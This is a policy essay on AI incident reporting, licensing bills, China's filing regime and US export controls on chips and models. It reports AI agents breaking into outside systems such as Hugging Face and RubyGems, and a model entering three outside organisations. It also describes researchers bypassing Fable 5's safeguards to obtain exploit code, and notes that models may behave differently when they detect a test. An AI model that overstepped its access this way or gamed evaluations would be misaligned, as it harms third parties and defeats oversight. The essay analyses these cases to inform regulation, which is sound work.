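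Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set dates in December. The article lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review.

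The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before any audit standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. The audits have no deadline. Still, an auditor with real access could have searched OpenAI's logs for something like RubyGems without waiting for a law to define it. Whether the auditors get that access depends on contracts the companies are now negotiating.

### Objections and replies

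The most serious objection is that companies will underreport. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. Reporting may invite lawsuits and bad publicity, and a company that stays silent may never be found out. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. It has since published its own framework for disclosing such incidents, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should widen the existing laws.

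There are almost no figures to test this with. California's first public summary is due in 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. In Europe, the Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and, if Reuters is right, the wiki incident. The known failures are more informative than such counts. Independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems incident, and Anthropic didn't notice until August that a model had entered an outside system in January.

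Fines are one way to make companies report, and they vary widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while a missed report in California costs at most $1 million. But fines cannot deter companies from staying silent about events the law does not cover. They may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting them. Aviation rules protect people who report incidents from some sanctions. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could similarly treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. That seems sensible so long as the protection covers only the regulator's penalties and victims can still sue.

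Employees are another source of information. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. S.B. 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only catastrophic risks and violations of S.B. 53 itself. An engineer who wanted to tell the state about RubyGems would have faced the same narrow definitions as the company, although California's general whistleblower law might have protected them.

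Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The laws already mostly meet this concern, since developers may redact what they publish and California keeps incident reports out of its public records. If anything, the secrecy goes too far. California may share a report with the federal government but not with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. LawAI proposes letting officials send those developers confidential alerts. A warning from OpenAI might also have helped the maintainers of RubyGems act sooner. According to Willison, they took more than two months to patch the flaw that the agents had reportedly tried to exploit.

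The last objection is that reporting creates paperwork but gives regulators no power. LawAI points out that this is largely true in California. A developer can satisfy S.B. 53 with a few lines on when the incident happened, why it counts, whether the company was using the model internally, and roughly what went wrong. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services order an investigation. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep evidence for five years.

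The AI Office can already demand information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that it did so over Hugging Face and over an Anthropic model that entered three outside organisations, after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. EU law does not require an independent investigation. Even with stronger powers to investigate, officials would usually learn of a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong, so some legislators want the government to be able to block a model before release.

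## The case for licensing advanced models

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Supporters accept the delay because some releases could do irreversible harm. For example, if a company published the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, neither a recall nor a lawsuit could reverse a resulting epidemic.

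Developers also have little incentive to wait, since they collect much of the profit from an early release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Brad Carson's advocacy group ARI and allies such as Consumer Reports argued in a letter to the Senate that the government should therefore set binding safety standards itself (ARI, 2026). They also want independent evaluators to examine models before companies deploy them, internally or publicly. The letter stops a little short of proposing a licence, because a company could meet both demands without asking permission.

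### From application to withdrawal

No country has yet licensed a frontier model based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the bills before Congress and the practice of other industries show fairly clearly what the steps would be. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and wants to sell access to it.

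A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act does not require a licence, but its trigger is typical. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial later modification. Higher tiers depend on how much the developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

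Critics suspect that large companies would welcome licensing because it would keep out competitors, and OpenAI did call for it in 2023. A high trigger answers much of this objection. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $110 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company with that budget can afford to apply for a licence. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* makes a similar point about spending tiers, which spare smaller firms the paperwork. Waiting is probably a heavier burden than paperwork, though, because a start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell, while Google still has income from its other products.

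The company then submits its safety case. It might use test results to argue that the model cannot break into well-defended systems. If the model can break in, the company would have to argue that its safeguards stop customers from using that ability, and report how long skilled testers needed to get past them. It would also have to explain how it protects the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

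Someone other than the company should check this evidence. That could be a private assessor or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce unit that tests advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal testing requirement, suggests that government tests could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. But it warns that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

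Officials then approve the model, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The law needs to give them a deadline and specify what happens if they miss it. An understaffed agency will let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will delay every applicant if it counts as refusal.

An approval could require the company to sell only to verified security firms at first, watch for misuse, and apply again after a major change to the model. These conditions work only if the company hosts the model itself. Supporters of open-weight models therefore object that a licence with monitoring conditions would in effect ban publishing weights and hurt the universities and small firms that depend on free models.

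One answer is for an agency to license hosted access first and decide whether to license publication of the weights after, say, six months of use has shown what customers do with the model. By then other models would probably have caught up, so publishing the weights would add less risk. This would still slow open developers down, and some couldn't afford to host a model for six months.

A company that is denied a license needs a way to appeal. US courts already review agency decisions, but a case can easily take a year, and by then the model may be obsolete. A quick review by officials who had no part in the first decision would be more useful, and the company could still go to court if that failed.

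Finally, the government needs a way to withdraw approval. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would not stop downloaded copies, so a regulator has to be much more certain that a model is safe before it lets a company publish the weights.

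### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Drug approval is probably the most familiar precedent. A company must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then approves the drug if the evidence shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A licence for AI could widen access in similar stages, starting with a few trusted customers before the public.

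The analogy with drug approval fails because the harms of AI are harder to measure. A drug trial can compare the number of heart attacks among patients who took the drug and patients who took a placebo. The worst harms from AI would be rare events that nobody would want to provoke in a trial, and a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects a test. Customers also find uses for a general-purpose model that its developer didn't anticipate.

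Aircraft regulators guard against rare disasters by requiring approval in advance. Before an airliner carries passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design, the factory's production system and the individual aircraft. The manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can defend such a number because they know how metal fatigues and can test parts until they break. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

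Aviation also offers a warning about letting companies check their own products. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators were still able to ground the rest of the fleet.

The closest match for a licence to train a model is the licensing of nuclear power, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls the building of a reactor as well as its operation. Officials can therefore object before the owner has spent billions of dollars on it. But a model is harder to contain than a reactor, because a thief can copy its weights onto a few disks. Opponents of licensing point out that the Commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs, cheap gas and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain a lot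 of that gap, so licensing is only partly to blame. Even so, a delay a small fraction as long would make an AI model worthless.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

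| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| May a company release a model? | Only with approval | Only if it meets federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can still block it | Yes, unless the government blocks it |
| Who tests it? | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |

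Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, sets up a licence in the strict sense. If the regulator were too busy to review a model, the company would have to wait under MONITOR but could start selling under the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER also sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials who wanted to block a model would have fewer criteria to judge it by, and the company would have fewer to meet.

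The SAFE draft applies earlier than the MONITOR Act, because its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it. That matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into from an internal test. A licence for public release would have come too late. SAFE might not have prevented the break-in either, because it began during a test. Evaluators inside the company would also need some say in how it runs its tests. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had himself called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas.

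SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help people who now have to prove negligence from records they don't hold. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would mean developers face consequences for neglecting their other duties. Congress would need to write the liability provision carefully, because regulatory approval can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker.

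The sponsors describe their bill as a minimum that states may exceed. It includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). (The draft would let CAISI limit the pace of development as well, which goes beyond licensing a finished model.)

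Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as SAFE's main weakness. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, companies would not face its main requirements until January 2029. A shorter delay would be better, but CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators before it could judge models.

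The revised FRONTIER Act's political prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the June draft, introduced the original bill with her and four cosponsors in July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. He has not formally joined the revision. One of those cosponsors praised the July bill for replacing a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which may have made it harder for Republicans to support.

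Senate negotiators tried a different bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the federal government block releases and imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

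A more patient approach is to collect evidence before deciding on licences. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a federal testing programme to give lawmakers data on what advanced systems can do. The version before the U.S. Senate requires a plan that uses the test results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements. Waiting for the results would probably produce better standards than Congress could write now, but a dangerous model might appear before the plan is ready.

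### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval by law. The provider of a public chatbot must assess its own model and send the results to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews them and passes the file to the national Cyberspace Administration. Chinese law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the provider can't properly launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

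A technical document from 2024 sets out the tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer, so that a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. So a government can review hundreds of models before release without stopping its industry, and Chinese developers have since produced models that American companies are keen to use. But most of the tests are for forbidden content, starting with political content, which an official can check for by reading the answers. Finding out whether a model can run a cyberattack by itself takes much more work, so the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how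 long a review of catastrophic risks would take.

### Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

The United States may already have something like a licence. President Trump set up a voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the scheme allows a review of up to 30 days before release, focused on cyber capabilities. However, the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

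Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

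The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses this sequence to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but HSF Kramer, writing for business clients, also warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. However, no statute required OpenAI to wait, and the delay lasted only 12 days.

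"Licensing in practice" still seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed to its release. This one case does not show that every later model has needed permission, but Hashim and colleagues think the practice has continued. They describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

If so, it is a licence without most of the steps that make licensing fair. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent.) A company can't prepare a safety case for a standard it hasn't seen, and a court would struggle to tell whether officials had applied the standard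 evenly. The Center worries that a president could give early access to one political party and not the other, or delay a company that competes with one his family has invested in.

The Center leaves open the possibility that the government should sometimes block a model. It wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also proposes strengthening the order, by relying on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. Both proposals would replace informal pressure with something closer to a proper licence.

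### When blocking is worth the cost

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a model that goes on to do great harm, or hold back a safe one, so that people lose months of its benefits. If officials care only about the expected cost, they should block a release when

p × H > B

Here p is the probability that the release causes the harm, H is the size of the harm and B is the benefit lost by waiting.

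Take some invented figures. The possible harm is $1 trillion, a three-month delay costs $2 billion, and the best estimate of the probability is 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then $1 billion, which is less than the cost of delay, so the regulator should approve the model. But nobody can estimate such a probability precisely. Suppose it could be ten times lower or ten times higher:

| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Decision |
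|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Approve |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Block |

If the three probabilities seem equally likely, the regulator should use their average, which is about 1 in 270 and comes mostly from the highest of the three. The expected harm is then $3.7 billion, so the regulator should block the release, even though it would approve it under two of the three probabilities. This is a good reason for caution when harms are very large and hard to estimate.

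The calculation assumes, however, that waiting prevents the harm. If three months of review would find and fix only half of the dangerous flaws, the delay would prevent $1.85 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion, and immediate approval would again be the better choice. A 30-day review that caught half the flaws would still be well worth the delay, which would cost about $670 million at the same rate. Whether delay is a good objection to licensing therefore depends mostly on how much the tests find, and how quickly.

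Officials may worry more about approving a harmful model than about delaying a useful one, because the victims of a bad approval appear on the news, while nobody can name the patients a delayed model would have helped. Critics of the FDA have complained about the same bias in drug approval for decades. Firm deadlines and published reasons for each refusal would help somewhat, because outsiders could then see how often the regulator refuses a license and why.

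The estimate of harm should also count only the harm that the release would add. If people can already download a comparable model from a Chinese developer, blocking an American one prevents little harm and still deprives its customers of the benefits. Licensing does the most good when a model is well ahead of anything available elsewhere. How long it stays ahead depends partly on who else can buy the chips to train a rival.

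## The case for export controls on chips and models

Training a model that can compete with the best American ones takes thousands of advanced chips, and very few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's in Taiwan. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can inspect, whereas a training method can be sent abroad by email. Supporters of export controls therefore think chips are the input to frontier AI that a government can most easily deny to a rival.

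With fewer chips, a rival can do fewer and smaller training runs, so its companies fall behind and its armed forces get weaker tools. The controls also give the United States some say over who trains large models abroad, because officials can attach conditions to any sale they approve. Unlike the licensing bills, the controls need no new law.

### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list that describes items by their technical specifications. Exporters look up their product and its destination to see whether they need a licence. If they do, BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. For some destinations the rules set a "presumption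 of denial", so officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a very good reason not to. For others, they decide case by case.

US export controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. Someone who ships a listed chip from Singapore to China needs American permission. A related rule covers some foreign products made with American technology, so US law can bind a factory in Taiwan.

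Other rules depend on the customer or the use. Sellers need a licence to supply even many ordinary products to organisations on BIS's Entity List, and BIS also restricts sales for certain purposes, such as military intelligence in China or Russia. Under the deemed export rule, a company in California needs the same licence to show controlled technology to a Chinese engineer as to send it to China.

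BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, which the public may never see. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule.

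### The chip rules since 2022

The controls on AI chips began with letters from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022. On 7 October, BIS issued a public rule that required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence for a year. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

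In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connections and began to rate chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length stops a company from changing the score by quoting a different format. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence for China, as did some less powerful chips, depending on their performance per unit of area. Nvidia then built the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its performance density would have needed a licence.

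Policy has swung back and forth since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April and announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule. That summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, if the government got 25 percent.

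The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out that decision on 15 January 2026. It moved exports from the United States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips below two limits. The scores here follow from the manufacturers' published speeds:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Policy for export to China |
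|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The conditions are strict as written. A company's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its total shipments to US customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

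Shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so an H200 bound for a Chinese buyer must normally pass through the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance, which is presumably how it collects its 25 percent.

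Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add three export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require chips to have built-in checks, and the Match Act covers the machines that make chips.

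By October the full House had passed one version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the chip measures the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 8 December the House text contained all three measures, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, predicted that Congress would pass them within days.

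Until it does, the January rule applies. The ban on Blackwell chips would change less than it seems to, since officials are already supposed to refuse those sales. But putting the ban in a statute would make it harder to undo, because a president can quickly rewrite a BIS rule without Congress. Officials could still approve H200 sales case by case.

### The order to Anthropic

Until June 2026 the government had enforced AI export controls almost entirely against hardware. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software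 flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

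The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal penalties. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there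 is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some basis for concern about this risk, but knows of no precedent for using this section to restrict foreigners from every country.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if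 the result is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that officials have not openly chosen between two tests for controlling a model. They could control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The broader test is easier to apply, and nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but this test would cover nearly every frontier model.

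On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier and wider access to important new models. *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organisations.

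Four House members, two from each party, had meanwhile written to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence ground, but it is weaker for the emerging-technology ground because the members were asking about a requirement in that section of the statute.

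Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme under order 14409. This is probably the most awkward part of the episode for supporters of licensing. The government got a safer filter and better access to future models within three weeks, but it did so through a private letter with no published standard.

### Whether remote use is an export

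When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border, so it is unclear what Anthropic has exported.

Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest thing to control because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people it might need to fix the flaw. The government could instead control certain answers. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working code for a cyberattack might well qualify. That would justify stopping dangerous answers, but most of what Fable writes is not dangerous. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

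Commerce's past advice suggests that it lacks authority over remote use. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no software or technology changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, partly on the ground that it exceeded Commerce's authority. The order's withdrawal 18 days later left the extent of that authority unresolved.

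Whether remote use counts as an export matters just as much for chips as for models. A Chinese developer that cannot import Blackwell chips can rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. If a non-Chinese company owns the data centre, the chips never go to China, and on BIS's traditional reading the rental is not an export either. It would be odd to treat a Canadian's chat with Fable as an export but not a Chinese company's use of 10,000 American chips to train a model.

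### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers have to work from sales figures, resellers' advertisements and the few known cases.

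The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which compiles press reports, Commerce began examining the company in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped supplying Megaspeed that June and never received an "is informed" letter about the company. If so, BIS suspected Megaspeed for a year or more without sending Nvidia such a letter, a tool it later used against Anthropic in an afternoon.

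Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. He said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. A public Senate hearing followed on 3 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes some of the momentum behind the defence bill's chip measures to criticism of Huang from both parties.

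On 8 December prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, with conspiring to divert more than 1,000 Nvidia servers to China, some of them for Megaspeed (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026). The indictment also names two former officials of an American server maker, whom prosecutors first charged in March. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* puts the whole alleged scheme at $2.5 billion, though no court has yet tested the accusations.

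A typical server holds eight chips, so 1,000 servers hold 8,000. If these were H100s running at half their peak speed, they could train a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 in about 111 days. At an assumed $300,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy around 67,000 chips. In five weeks, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier law. Export controls can therefore keep out most of the chips a country wants and still let in enough for a few very large training runs. They do more to limit how many companies can train such models, how many experiments those companies can run first, and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

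The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to enforce export controls. It spent $122 million on enforcement and has asked for $301 million. As of July, it had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global.

### Time bought, or self-reliance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale and measures how long Chinese models take to match each American advance. For models released from 2023 to 2025, it found that the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

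Supporters attribute this delay to the controls. They argue that China has excellent researchers, plenty of electricity and a government willing to fund its AI companies, so something else must be holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. Smuggling also supports this view, because smugglers would have little reason to risk prison for foreign servers if domestic ones could replace them.

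Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese company that wanted AI chips would have bought Nvidia's, and Huawei would have struggled to find customers. Beijing now discourages companies from buying even the chips that Washington allows. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Scarcity may also have pushed DeepSeek and others to find training methods that need fewer chips. But China's 2015 industrial plan already aimed for the country to make most of its own chips, so the controls can at most have sped up its drive for self-sufficiency.

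Both readings could be right at different times. In an invented example, China without controls buys a million foreign chips a year, and its own factories start at 200,000 and grow output by 30 percent annually. With controls, it gets only 200,000 foreign chips a year, mostly smuggled, but its own output grows by 60 percent annually. The controls cut its first-year supply from 1.2 million chips to 400,000. The gap nearly closes by the fifth year, and in the sixth China has about 2.3 million chips with controls, compared with 1.7 million without them.

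The seven-month lag cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how long it would have been without controls. The House committees found that Chinese developers also copied capabilities from American models, which would narrow the gap whatever chips they had. A better test would compare growth in China's yearly output of working AI chips, adjusted for performance, with growth in Chinese industries that faced no foreign controls. Unusually fast growth in chip output after 2022 would support the critics. The price of Nvidia servers on China's black market would also be useful evidence. A large premium over the American price means that domestic chips are still a poor substitute, and a shrinking premium means that the controls are losing their effect.

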